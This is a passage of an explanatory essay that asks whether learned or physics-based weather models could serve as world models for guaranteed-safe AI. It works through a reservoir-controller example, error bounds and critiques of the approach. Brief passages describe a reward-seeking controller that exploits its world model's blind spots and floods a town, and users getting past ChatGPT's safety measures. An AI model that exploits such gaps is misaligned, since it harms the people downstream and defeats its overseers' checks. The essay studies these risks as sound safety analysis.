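| Method | Inputs | Variation explained | Typical error in cloud cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 5 | 94.0% | 10 percentage points |
| Network | 5 | 96.2% | 8 percentage points |
| Network | 24 | about 98% | 5.5 percentage points |

The formula's typical error was about a quarter larger than that of a network with the same inputs. It was almost twice that of the best network, partly because that network used extra inputs that the search software could not handle. The formula has 11 adjustable numbers, while a network with 24 inputs and the architecture that Grundner and colleagues describe has about 10,000.

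In return, the researchers could find and repair a mistake in the formula. They calculated its slope and saw that it predicted more cloud cover as humidity fell in very dry air at average temperatures. They added a condition that prevents this, which affects about 1% of cases and did not reduce accuracy. The 24-input network made the same mistake above 95% humidity, and the researchers judged that a similar repair would be difficult.

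The formula also needed less data to adapt to a new dataset. After retuning on a single column of ERA5 data from one moment, it had a mean squared error of 148 on the whole dataset, against about 200 for the best networks. With many more examples, the networks were again more accurate.

A good formula can still fail inside a complete model, where its errors affect everything else. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) therefore put the formula into ICON, a physics-based climate model, and used an algorithm to adjust 24 of the model's constants to fit observations. In a 20-year simulation, the typical error in cloud cover was 15% lower worldwide, and about 75% lower over the Southern Ocean, than in the old version of ICON with similar automatic tuning. Over Canada and Greenland, where ICON already produced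 too much cloud, the new version produced even more.

They also warmed the simulated sea by 4 °C, as in the test that NeuralGCM failed. High clouds rose and low clouds became rarer in most regions, as other models and some observations suggest they should, though nobody can verify the exact amounts. The test was easier than NeuralGCM's because ICON kept its conventional formulas for everything except cloud cover.

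### Formulas written by language models

Language models can now take over some of this work, including programming. In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) tested them on how rain forms in warm clouds, where droplets grow by colliding and merging. The benchmark was a detailed simulation of the droplets that requires too much computation to use in a weather or climate model.

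The first task was to turn published formulas into working code without human help. Ten language models each made ten attempts at each of four schemes. For the two easiest schemes, 99 and 94 of the 100 programs passed basic tests, which included conserving water and running stably. For the other two, 85 and 74 did. The lowest figure is partly unfair to the models, because they were not given the paper with that scheme's rate equations.

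Inventing a better scheme was harder. Each language model made ten attempts, with four rounds of feedback from the training simulations. On simulations held back until the end, 19 of the 100 resulting schemes predicted the mass of rain better than the best published one. That scheme had been fitted to different data, however, and when Lamb retuned its constants to the new simulations, only two of the 100 still beat it, by a small margin. Both came from Claude Opus 5.5. The better one kept part of the published scheme's structure and changed its correction factors.

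Lamb also compared the formulas with neural networks. Several retuned formulas predicted the mass of rain about as well as the networks, while being easier to read and needing far less computing. One network, SuperdropNet, was best at predicting when cloud water turns to rain. The comparison may understate what networks can do, because Lamb's rebuilt SuperdropNet did not reach the accuracy originally reported for long simulations.

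People can read and question a scheme written this way, as they can any other parameterisation. But Lamb warns that language models can produce large programs with subtle errors, and it is unclear whether they find new physics or mostly recombine existing ideas. Lamb tested the schemes only on an isolated patch of cloud, so their performance inside a complete weather or climate model is unknown.

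## What a safety proof would need from a weather model

A safety proof needs more from a world model than parts that people can read and repair, such as a formula for cloud cover. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir above a town. The operator rewards the system for storing as much water as possible for the summer. The safety specification allows a flood probability of at most 1 in 10,000 over any ten days. Dalrymple and colleagues mention dams among the infrastructure that guaranteed-safe AI could help secure.

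The reservoir collects rain from 500 square kilometres of land, and 60% of the rain runs off, so each millimetre adds 0.3 million cubic metres of water. There is room for another 20 million. The river can carry 8.64 million cubic metres a day through the town without flooding it. If R millimetres fall in one day, the town floods when

0.3·R > 20 + 8.64, or R > 95

If the AI system had started releasing water at the safe rate two days earlier, there would be room for another 17.28 million cubic metres, and it would take 153 millimetres of rain to cause a flood. But if the rain then didn't come, the operator would have wasted that water, so the system has to act on a forecast. The gates don't affect the weather, so the weather model can predict it without considering what the system does. Assuming engineers have modelled the reservoir and the river correctly, only the weather is in doubt.

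A limit of 1 in 10,000 over ten days is about one flood in 274 years. Testing can't establish that the risk is this low. After N independent ten-day periods without a flood, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a flood in each period is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 periods without a flood, or about 820 years.

### Where the weather models fall on the scale

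Dalrymple and colleagues define their 0-to-5 scale of world models clearly enough to place most weather models on it, though they do not place any themselves.

GraphCast is a black-box simulator, so it is at Level 1. It also fits this specification poorly, because a single forecast can predict whether there will be a flood but can't assign a probability to it.

GenCast is at Level 1 for the same reason, but it produces probabilities. If the flood probability were exactly at the limit, 100,000 ten-day forecasts would contain about ten floods. Running those forecasts at GenCast's published speed would take about 8,900 chip-hours, or nine hours on 1,000 chips. Where no proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm that converges as computation increases. A quantitative guarantee relative to GenCast is therefore feasible today. It would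 describe how often GenCast's simulated rain causes a flood, so it would be useful to the town only if that rain is realistic.

Experts can audit NeuralGCM's solver, as Level 3 requires, but its network is at Level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a model to mix levels, such as by combining a rigorous model of a system's sensors with a weaker model of the people around it. However, a proof is only as strong as the weakest part it relies on. NeuralGCM's network determines the forecast rainfall, so NeuralGCM is at Level 1 for a proof about the reservoir.

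The IFS comes closest to Level 3. Its formulas are open to audit, and its ensemble supplies probabilities. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a physics-based simulator can have explicit conditions for its validity, whereas a learned one depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. For example, the IFS assumes a balance between pressure and weight, so an auditor knows to be suspicious of its violent updraughts. However, an audit can establish only that a fitted constant is plausible. ECMWF also adjusts the random changes in its ensemble to match past errors, so the probabilities are partly fitted too.

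None of these models reaches Level 4, which requires a proof of soundness. Level 5 is impossible for any reservoir, because the specification would have to hold in every possible world, including those with storms that would overfill any dam.

### What soundness requires

Dalrymple and colleagues write that when engineers can build an adequate world model by hand, it would be at Level 4 or 5. If they mean this of all hand-built models, the IFS is a counterexample. Their leading examples are controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, in settings that engineers know well or can control. Even in those settings, building a model by hand doesn't prove that it is sound.

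A simplified model is sound if it allows everything that the detailed physics can do. For every detailed state, the model's predictions from a simplified description of that state must include what the physics produces one step later, described in the same simplified terms. A sound model may also predict outcomes that never happen.

For example, a simple reservoir model might record the water level only in bands of ten percentage points. If the real level is between 70% and 80% and can rise by 0 to 12 points in the next six hours, it could end up anywhere from 70% to 92%, so a sound model has to list the bands 70–80, 80–90 and 90–100. A modeller might instead add the average rise to the middle of the band, which gives 75 + 6 = 81 and the single band 80–90. That prediction will often be right, but the model is unsound because it leaves out two possible bands, including 90–100, which matters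 most to the town.

The IFS resembles the second model. Two afternoons can have the same average humidity over a grid cell, yet showers may drop 20 millimetres of rain on one and 100 on the other. The convection scheme calculates one typical effect for both. An ensemble of 50 forecasts adds more possibilities but is still only a sample of them. The balance assumption also excludes some motions that occur in real air.

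Numerical analysts can estimate the error that comes from solving equations on a grid in finite steps. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) cites this as an advantage of traditional methods over learned ones. But these estimates compare the computed solution with the exact solution of the same equations, so they don't test whether the equations describe clouds correctly.

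### How often the model may be wrong

If nobody can prove that a weather model covers every possibility, someone could try to estimate how often it fails to. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. Let ε be the largest chance that the model is wrong at any one step, and n the number of steps. If a proof shows that the controller is safe relative to the model, the controller is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

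(1 − ε)ⁿ

A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps has n = 40:

| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | Probability of safety over ten days |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | at least 0.669 |
| 0.001 | at least 0.961 |
| 0.0000025 | at least 0.9999 |

An error rate ε of 1 in 1,000 allows a flood probability of up to 3.9%, almost 400 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. For small ε, the chance of at least one error is about 40ε, so ε can be at most about 2.5 in a million. This leaves no allowance for floods that the model itself predicts. If those account for half the limit, ε can be at most about 1.25 in a million.

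Every forecast is slightly wrong, so ε has to refer to errors that matter, such as rain outside the range the model allows. The bound is then pessimistic because it counts every such error as a flood, even though unexpected rain does no harm when the reservoir is half empty. An engineer could count only underestimates that occur when the reservoir is nearly full, but would then have far fewer past cases for estimating how often they happen.

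Data are scarce even without that restriction. ERA5 contains about 127,000 six-hour steps since 1940. Even if a model had been right at every step without training on any of them, the rule of 3/N would show only that ε is below about 24 in a million, a bound ten times too high. Engineers could pool records from many reservoirs, but nearby reservoirs flood in the same storms, and a low average error rate across all of them would not establish a low rate at this one.

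Researchers have other ways to estimate how far a learned world model departs from its real environment. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that these estimates are conservative and often assume that the kind of data stays the same or that the AI system has already explored every state.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The scores in which learned models beat physics-based ones are averages, and an average says little about ε. Say one model's forecast of daily rain is always 5 millimetres too low. Another is off by 1 millimetre on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and misses 200 millimetres on the remaining day. Their root mean square errors are

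- always 5 mm too low: 5 mm
- usually 1 mm off: √((9,999 × 1² + 1 × 200²)/10,000) ≈ 2.2 mm

The second model scores more than twice as well, but the town floods if the operator relies on it. The operator can compensate for a constant error of 5 millimetres by keeping another 1.5 million cubic metres of the reservoir empty.

An average ε also doesn't show when the errors occur. A model might have an average ε of 2.5 in a million but make all its errors in the stormiest 1% of ten-day periods. In those periods ε would be 250 in a million, and the chance of an error within ten days would be about 1%. A guarantee that must hold for every starting condition in a large set would fail in the weather for which the town needs it. The FourCastNet networks trained on data without strong cyclones had a fault of this kind, which ordinary global scores did not reveal.

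The AI system can make the effects of model errors worse. Wang and colleagues warn that a system that searches for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes its world model predicts too optimistically. The reservoir controller earns its reward by storing water. If the model underestimates one type of storm, the controller can learn to keep the reservoir full ahead of those storms, because this never causes a flood in the model. The controller could then be proved safe relative to the model and still cause a real flood.

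### Worst-case bounds and chaos

A safety engineer might therefore prefer to track the largest possible error. She would start with the uncertainty in the analysis, work out how much each step could enlarge it, and check that even the worst result causes no flood. This method is rigorous, but chaos makes it almost useless after a few days.

A typical forecast error may take two days to double, but a rigorous bound has to assume the fastest growth possible anywhere. If an error can at worst double every six hours, the bound on an initial uncertainty of 0.1 °C grows to about 100 °C after ten doublings, or two and a half days, which is still valid but too wide to rule out any weather.

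Hsiang and colleagues ran into this difficulty with neural operators, networks that learn to turn one continuous field, such as a map of temperature, into another. They calculated how far a network's output departs from a known equation and converted this into an upper limit on the error in its solution. For an equation that describes waves close to resonance, the certified limit was about 26,000 times the actual error (18 compared with 0.0007). They had measured the departure from the equation tightly, but converting it into an error limit required assuming the worst conditions throughout. They report that for chaotic systems such limits grow exponentially with time and become too loose to be informative.

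Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that chaos makes accurate world models impossible, and give several replies:

- **A world model can include its own uncertainty.** The guarantee then becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This is reasonable, but the result for the reservoir might be an honest flood probability of 1 in 50, which doesn't meet the specification.
- **A dangerous AI system would need good predictions too.** If it can carry out complicated plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. That is an argument about AI systems that escape human control. A reservoir controller can flood a town without any plan, simply because it didn't expect the rain.
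- **Every safety method relies on beliefs about the world.** A world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't supply a small ε.

Chaos is less of a problem for probabilities than for worst-case bounds. A forecast's uncertainty stops growing once it covers the normal range of weather. Nobody can forecast the rain on a particular day a month ahead, but past records show roughly how often more than 95 millimetres fall. For the reservoir, this means relying on rainfall statistics instead of certainty about the rain.

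### Calibrated ensembles

An ensemble is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. If a calibrated ensemble gave a flood probability below 1 in 10,000, the specification would seem to hold.

But an ensemble of 50 forecasts can't directly give a probability between 0 and 2%. To estimate one, a statistician has to fit a curve to the forecasts and extend it beyond the wettest of them. For example, the forecasts of one day's rain might have an average of 40 millimetres and a standard deviation of 15. The chance of more than 95 millimetres is then about 1 in 8,000 if they follow the normal bell curve, but about 1 in 400 if they follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve often used for rain. Fifty forecasts are too few to tell these curves apart reliably. A much larger ensemble avoids the need to fit a curve, but its extreme forecasts still have to be realistic.

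Checking the calibration of such small probabilities is just as hard. Even if the probabilities are right, it takes about 100,000 forecasts of a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding before ten floods are expected. Calibration also holds only on average, so an ensemble that overestimates winter rain and underestimates summer rain can look calibrated over the year.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose an engineer has a model's rain forecasts for 199 past days that it did not train on. She subtracts each forecast from the rain that actually fell, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and takes the 190th, say 18 millimetres. If the next forecast is 40 millimetres, she predicts that no more than 58 will fall. Such predictions will hold at least 95% of the time, because the next error is equally likely to take any of 200 places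 in the ranking, and the first 190 are within the margin.

Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues (2024), in *Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to a learned weather model for the Nordic region. The method gave calibrated error bounds for every variable, place and lead time, with very little computation and no change to the model. It suits black-box simulators because the engineer doesn't need to understand the network.

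The 95% margin assumes that the next case is interchangeable with past ones. Climate change and model upgrades violate this assumption, as do stormy spells, when one large error tends to follow another. The 95% is also an average over all days, so the margin may fail much more often on the wettest days.

The method needs a lot of data when the allowed failure rate is very small. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs at least 9,999 past cases. With fewer, even the largest past error is not a safe enough margin. If each case is a separate ten-day period, 9,999 cases require 274 years of forecasts.

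### Sets of possible weather

The engineer could also leave out probabilities and have the world model define a set of things the weather might do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for human behaviour and other highly complex systems.

For the reservoir, the set might contain every pattern of rain with at most 150 millimetres on one day and almost none on the others. The wettest day would bring in 45 million cubic metres, of which the river could carry away 8.64 million. The operator would have to keep more than 36 million cubic metres empty all year, instead of 20 million. The proof would be simple and easy to audit, but the lost storage might be worth more than what the AI system gains by clever timing.

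A forecast can shrink the set. If the forecast for a dry week rules out more than 30 millimetres of rain on any day, the reservoir needs only about 0.4 million cubic metres of room and can be nearly full. But the proof then depends on the forecast never missing a storm, so the engineer must again estimate ε.

The set can also consist of models. Delgrange describes safe policy improvement, a method that keeps every model that fits the data and accepts a new way of acting only if it is an improvement under all of them. It works for problems with few possible states, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to more general problems. In a looser version, the operator could require a release plan to be safe under the IFS, GenCast and the AIFS. This would protect the town against a mistake in one model but not against a mistake they share. GenCast and the AIFS were both trained on ERA5, and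 both of ECMWF's ensembles underestimated the rain from Storm Hans.

### Monitoring the model while it runs

Another option is to accept that the world model will sometimes fail and to watch for signs of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring an AI system in use and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the world model. Zou similarly argues that autonomous vehicles must detect when conditions leave the range in which engineers validated them and work out what this means for safety. Delgrange would have the verifier help with monitoring: it would keep checking the world model against new data, mark unfamiliar situations as uncertified, and send the AI system to collect more data where needed. His paper sets out a research agenda, and nobody has yet built the full system.

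At the reservoir, a monitor could compare the forecast with rain gauges and the water level every six hours. This helps only if the monitor detects an error early enough for the backup to act before a flood. In six hours, the backup can safely release 2.16 million cubic metres, which makes room for about 7 millimetres of rain. If a storm brings 60 millimetres more than forecast within six hours, the monitor will detect the error, but the backup can make room for only a small part of the extra rain. Monitoring works better for slow errors, such as forecasts of slightly too little rain over several weeks.

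The backup also needs a safe action, and the reservoir doesn't always have one. Keeping the gates closed lets the reservoir fill up, and opening them fully may flood the town.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying the AI system for a short period at a time and renewing the approval only if a new check succeeds. This should help, because one-day forecasts are more accurate than ten-day ones. But an allowance of 1 in 10,000 over ten days is only 1 in 100,000 per day, and with four steps a day ε still has to be 2.5 in a million. A one-day proof can also miss the need to release water two days before a storm. To prevent this, the specification has to require that the reservoir has enough room at the end of each day for whatever might come next.

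### What network verification can handle in 2026

Even if a learned weather model were accurate enough for a safety proof, someone would still have to prove properties of its output. Hsiang and colleagues did this for Nvidia's pretrained model for six-hour global forecasts. They proved that, for one starting state in July 2023, its forecast temperature did not exceed 47.240 °C anywhere in California. This bound covers the places between grid points as well as the grid points themselves, where the maximum is 47.194 °C. The model has 572.5 million parameters, making it the largest weather network with such a proof, and the proof took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor. The bound applies only to the network's output, so the real temperature could have been higher.

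The certificate covers one step from one exact starting state, but a safety proof for the reservoir would have to cover 40 steps from every state consistent with the observations. Hsiang and colleagues didn't attempt this because their bounds loosen exponentially with network depth once the input can vary.

The loosening comes from the basic method, interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. Let a and b each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes s = a + b and d = a − b, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes (s + d)/2, which equals a. But the method does not record how s and d are related, so it gives a range from −2 to 2, twice as wide as the true range. If this pattern repeats throughout, the range is 16 times too wide after one forecast step of eight layers and 256 times too wide after a second step. Better methods record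 some of these relationships, so their bounds loosen more slowly.

The annual competition for verification tools gives a broader picture. In each problem, a tool has to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in some range, or find an input that breaks them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks varied enormously in size, and so did the ranges of inputs:

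| Network | Parameters | Inputs the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | Changes to the pixels of particular images |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to every pixel of particular images |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every state of a system described by two to six numbers |

GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, fewer than the image classifier, so its size alone doesn't rule out a proof. The larger obstacles are that its input is about 470 million numbers and that a ten-day forecast requires running the network 40 times.

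AI systems may speed up progress on the tools, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect. Two developers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build the tool that came second in two months, and it settled 3,108 problems. But Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools as having given at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The simple proof checker in Dalrymple's gatekeeper plan would guard against such errors, but the competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

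The proofs for control systems are closest to the proof needed for the reservoir. They show that a system starting in any safe state stays safe. The reservoir's water level, inflow and few gate positions can be described with at most six numbers, so engineers could try to verify the controller on a small model of the reservoir for every pattern of rain in a chosen set. They would then use weather models and past records only to estimate the chance of rain outside that set.

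## Does the weather record count against explicit world models?

The argument from weather is strongest when it stresses that an explicit world model lost to learned ones even though conditions favoured it. We have no equation as dependable as the conservation of mass for economies or for what someone will do after reading a chatbot's advice, so explicit models of economies and people should lose by more.

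Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as versatile as a person.

The full argument is a composite of claims from different people. Meteorologists supply the record and Sutton the general rule. The conclusion resembles one that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, reached without mentioning weather. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he did not expect explicit software to beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best. (Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification.)

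Hatfield-Dodds was criticising plans to build verified software instead of generally capable AI. Guaranteed-safe AI allows the controller to be a neural network, and only the world model used to check it has to be readable. His point therefore applies to guaranteed-safe AI only if a weak world model forces the verifier to reject much of what a strong controller would do.

### Where weather differs from other domains

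The inference from weather to economies rests only on comparing their equations. But weather is also one of the best cases for a learned model because its archive is so large. GraphCast trained on about 57,000 global weather states, while quarterly economic figures since 1950 give a country about 300 data points. A common rule of thumb is that a model's error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. By that rule, the error would be √(57,000/300), or about 14, times larger for the economy. Limited data may be a handicap in weather too, since Nested-EAGLE, with only eight years of data, did no better than the GFS at forecasting conditions high in the atmosphere.

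The objection is therefore weaker for pandemics and grid failures, which are rare and so provide little data. It is strongest where data are plentiful and theory is poor, as with what people buy or write online. The weather archive also owes much of its quality to the physics-based system that produced ERA5, and most other domains have no similar system to clean up their records.

Forecasters also learn every day whether they were right. Frequent scoring helps developers find faults such as rain in deserts, and it lets users trust a network that nobody can read, because they can look up its record. A network that predicts how a new disease will spread gets one test per pandemic. Users then have little chance of finding out which model is better, so being able to question a model's assumptions matters more. However, daily scores also helped ECMWF improve the convection scheme in its physics-based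 model. An explicit model of pandemics would lack that help too, so infrequent scoring makes readability more useful without making readable models more accurate.

The laws of physics stay the same and the climate changes slowly, but Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that conditions will shift in most uses of AI, partly because powerful AI creates new situations. Their examples include a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without intervention. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may start driving more aggressively around them, which would make the safety record no longer applicable. When conditions shift, an explicit model has an advantage only if some part of it stays true. A change in other people's driving would invalidate a formula for how they drive, but not the formula for stopping distance. Shifting conditions therefore favour explicit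 models of machines much more than explicit models of people.

An attacker will search for weak points in a forecast, and a controller looking for the most profitable action may do so too, but the atmosphere does not. Suppose a world model misjudges one action in 100,000. Someone who picks actions at random will rarely encounter a mistake. A controller that compares a million actions will encounter about ten, and if a mistake makes a dangerous action look good, the controller will tend to choose that action.

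People can find such openings quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Good average scores for weather are therefore weak evidence that a learned model would hold up against an opponent. Explicit models can also fail against an opponent because of what they leave out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

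Forecasting also doesn't involve acting on the weather. A network trained on past weather can forecast ordinary summer days very well and still get the effect of irrigation wrong, so a lead in forecasting may not extend to predicting what a controller's actions will do. That counts against the objection, but less in domains where experiments are easy. An AI system that steers mobile-phone signals can vary them thousands of times a day and learn from the results, while nobody can experiment like that with a dam close to overflowing.

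The scores on which learned models won are averages, so they cannot show that learned models are a better basis for safety proofs, which need worst-case bounds. This limitation doesn't favor the IFS, because physics-based models also lack a usable worst-case bound.

Most of these differences make it harder to infer from weather forecasting that learned models will outperform explicit ones in other fields. But a bad explicit model of an economy is still bad, so defenders of guaranteed-safe AI still have to explain where a good enough model would come from.

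### Letting AI systems write the models

Dalrymple's answer, inspired by Sutton's essay, is a general modelling language that he calls a meta-ontology. An ontology lists the kinds of things in the world and the ways they can be related. A meta-ontology is a framework in which people or AI systems can write many such descriptions. Differential equations are one example, since the same notation can describe a swinging pendulum and a spreading infection.

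AI systems would do most of the writing. They would extract measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, take mathematical models from scientific papers, propose new models from data alone, and discuss the details with experts, much as programmers review each other's code. The models would also have to fit together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in the electricity grid model.

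In weather research, machines have produced small, readable models, including the cloud-cover formula and the rain schemes that language models wrote. The best neural networks still predicted cloud cover more accurately than the formula.

A harder problem for Dalrymple is that Sutton, in the passage Dalrymple quotes, calls the outside world endlessly complex. A model that captured all of that complexity would be far too long for anyone to audit. If AI systems wrote a world model of a million lines and a careful expert could check 200 lines an hour, one complete reading would take 5,000 hours, or about three working years. A major revision could require a second reading. Other AI systems could help with the audit, but then the experts would depend on the kind of system they set out to check.

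The plan therefore works best in domains where a short model is good enough, and the programme's selection criteria favour such domains. For early demonstrations, Dalrymple wanted domains that scientists broadly understand and can measure, where small differences in the starting conditions don't make the predictions unreliable. The remaining difficulty should come from the number of components or the amount of computation. A three-day weather forecast arguably meets these criteria. A three-week forecast of the weather on a particular day fails the one about starting conditions, and economies fail the first.

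His list of candidates does include "climate and weather prediction", especially for questions about interventions. It also includes the spread of infectious diseases and the demand for goods, which both depend on what people decide to do. The objection applies fully to those two.

### Using learned models as world models

Dalrymple and colleagues do not rule out trained simulators as world models, so a supporter of explicit world models could accept the weather result and use the better predictor.

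They see a danger in this, which is that many learned models are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Their proposed remedy is Bayesian. Instead of choosing the one theory that fits the data best, the system keeps every theory that fits and gives each a probability:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · P(T)

Here T is a theory, D is the data, P(T) is how plausible the theory was beforehand, and P(D | T) is how well it predicts the data.

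Suppose a grid operator has records of winter days down to −5 °C. Theory A is that each degree below zero adds 0.5 gigawatts of demand. Theory B agrees down to −8 °C but adds a full gigawatt for each degree below that, because people then switch on electric heaters. Both theories fit the records equally well, so the data cannot change their starting probabilities, which we can take to be 80% for A and 20% for B. At −15 °C, A predicts 7.5 extra gigawatts and B predicts 4 + 7 = 11. A system that kept only the likelier theory would plan for 7.5. A Bayesian system would keep both and report a 20% chance of 11, so an operator allowed at most a 1% risk of a blackout would have to prepare for 11.

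The method depends on having the right theory in its collection. If nobody thought of the heaters, theory B is missing and the system again gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Exact calculations also usually require too much computing, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, so developers need approximations that improve with more computing. Nobody has shown that these approximations remain reliable in a system as large as the atmosphere.

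Safety engineers raise a more basic doubt. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses self-driving cars that use machine learning to build a picture of their surroundings. Engineers need that picture to be accurate before they can vouch for the car, and the paper says that, from the dependability perspective, nobody can assure that it is. Better scores would not remove this doubt, because they don't show when the model will fail.

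Speed is one clear advantage of learned models as checkers. In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, the commenter who doubted that a readable model could keep up with an AI system also doubted that anyone could prove much about a simulation too demanding to run on many inputs. In 2020, for example, one ten-day IFS forecast took about 11,700 processor-core hours. Running 100,000 of them to estimate the reservoir's flood risk would take a machine with a million cores about 49 days, while GenCast could produce as many in nine hours on 1,000 chips. Where the guarantee is a statistical estimate rather than a proof, a fast model that nobody can read may be the only practical choice.

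Chaos limits both kinds of model, so it gives no reason to prefer either. When critics bring up chaos, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world. But some methods need much weaker beliefs than others. For example, a steel stop that keeps a dam's gates from opening past the safe flow protects the town from a sudden release, whatever the forecast, but not from the dam overflowing.

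### A checker need not be the best forecaster

A world model used for verification has to do less than a forecasting model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it need not predict everything or make precise predictions. A more abstract model can make verification easier, although it may predict less accurately.

Suppose an AI system plans drone deliveries from a depot. In still air the drone can fly 35 kilometres on one charge, so it can serve customers up to 17.5 kilometres away. In the strongest wind that engineers consider possible, it can fly only 20 kilometres. A very crude world model would treat the wind as always that strong, which would limit deliveries to customers within 10 kilometres. The planner can still use the best learned forecast to choose routes and departure times. The crude model only has to be right that the wind never exceeds the engineers' maximum.

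On a calm day the drone could reach customers up to 17.5 kilometres away, but the checker allows deliveries only within 10 kilometres. If customers are spread evenly around the depot, that area includes (10/17.5)², or 33%, of the customers within reach, so the checker blocks deliveries to the other two-thirds. A better model that can reliably rule out strong wind for the day might allow 28 kilometres of flight, enough for a round trip to customers 14 kilometres away, which would raise the share to 64%. Accuracy still matters a lot in a checker, because it reduces the number of harmless actions that the checker forbids.

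Serving a third of the customers would be a poor result for a delivery company, but it is far above Dalrymple's threshold of 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He derives the target from a simple game between two developers. Each can either use AI only with quantitative safety guarantees for some years or develop it without restrictions. Suppose the careful path earns a fraction α₀ of the full value for T years and the full value afterwards. With a yearly discount factor γ, its overall share of the value is

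α = α₀·(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

Dalrymple takes γ from an interest rate of 5.33%. The formula then gives:

| Years of restrictions | Share earned in those years | Overall share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 23% |
| 15 | 5% | 49% |
| 15 | 20% | 57% |
| 10 | 5% | 62% |

The first row shows how he thought people saw the approach in 2024. With those numbers, cooperation isn't worthwhile for either side. With a shorter delay, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers the careful path as long as it expects the other to take it too. Cutting the delay from 15 years to 10 helps more than raising the share from 5% to 20%. In this model, moderately weak performance is tolerable, and slow research is a bigger problem.

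The physics-based IFS achieved most of Pangu-Weather's improvement over a forecast from historical averages. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface five days ahead, the historical averages were off by about 83 metres, the IFS by 34 and Pangu-Weather by 30, so the IFS achieved roughly 92% of the improvement. A model with the second-best forecasts can therefore still provide most of the value, although a user's gains need not be proportional to this score and the IFS takes much more computing power to run.

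One reply is that customers compare products with each other rather than with a threshold. Dalrymple himself writes that a system's safety doesn't matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". An unchecked delivery company could serve every customer on calm days and accept the occasional crash. The 5% target makes sense if the main developers agree to hold back together, or if a regulator requires them to.

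Dalrymple and colleagues hope that the cost per system will fall with time. A company that relies on testing has to test every new AI system, while the same specification and proof method can work for many systems. The company could also reuse the drone's wind model with its next planner. But somebody has to keep the model up to date, and ECMWF's regular upgrades of the IFS suggest that this work will continue indefinitely.

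Caution is most limiting when the model has to cover human behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues would let the world model include a set of possible human reactions and require safety under all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology, and what share of valuable work AI could still do if people used it only where verification succeeds.

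If a chatbot's world model allows every reaction a person could possibly have, the verifier has to forbid nearly everything, because someone might react to almost any piece of advice by doing something harmful. If the model leaves out the strangest reactions, someone has to show, with evidence about real people, that those reactions are rare enough to ignore.

Dalrymple and colleagues have another reason to expect that a modest world model can be used to check a very capable AI system. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so the world may also be easier to describe than a good way of acting in it. But chess is an unusually easy case, because people invented its rules and have written them down in full. The main equations of the atmosphere also fit on a page, but forecasting rain takes many further formulas with constants fitted to data. Nobody has a similarly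 short set of equations for an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues say that only experience in each domain can settle whether a readable world model or a readable controller is easier to build.

### Proofs about models and proofs about the world

Some critics object to explicit world models for reasons unrelated to learned ones. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper considered Hatfield-Dodds's talk and a post by Andrew Dickson the two most substantive critiques.

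In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal design errors. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer had no faulty transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

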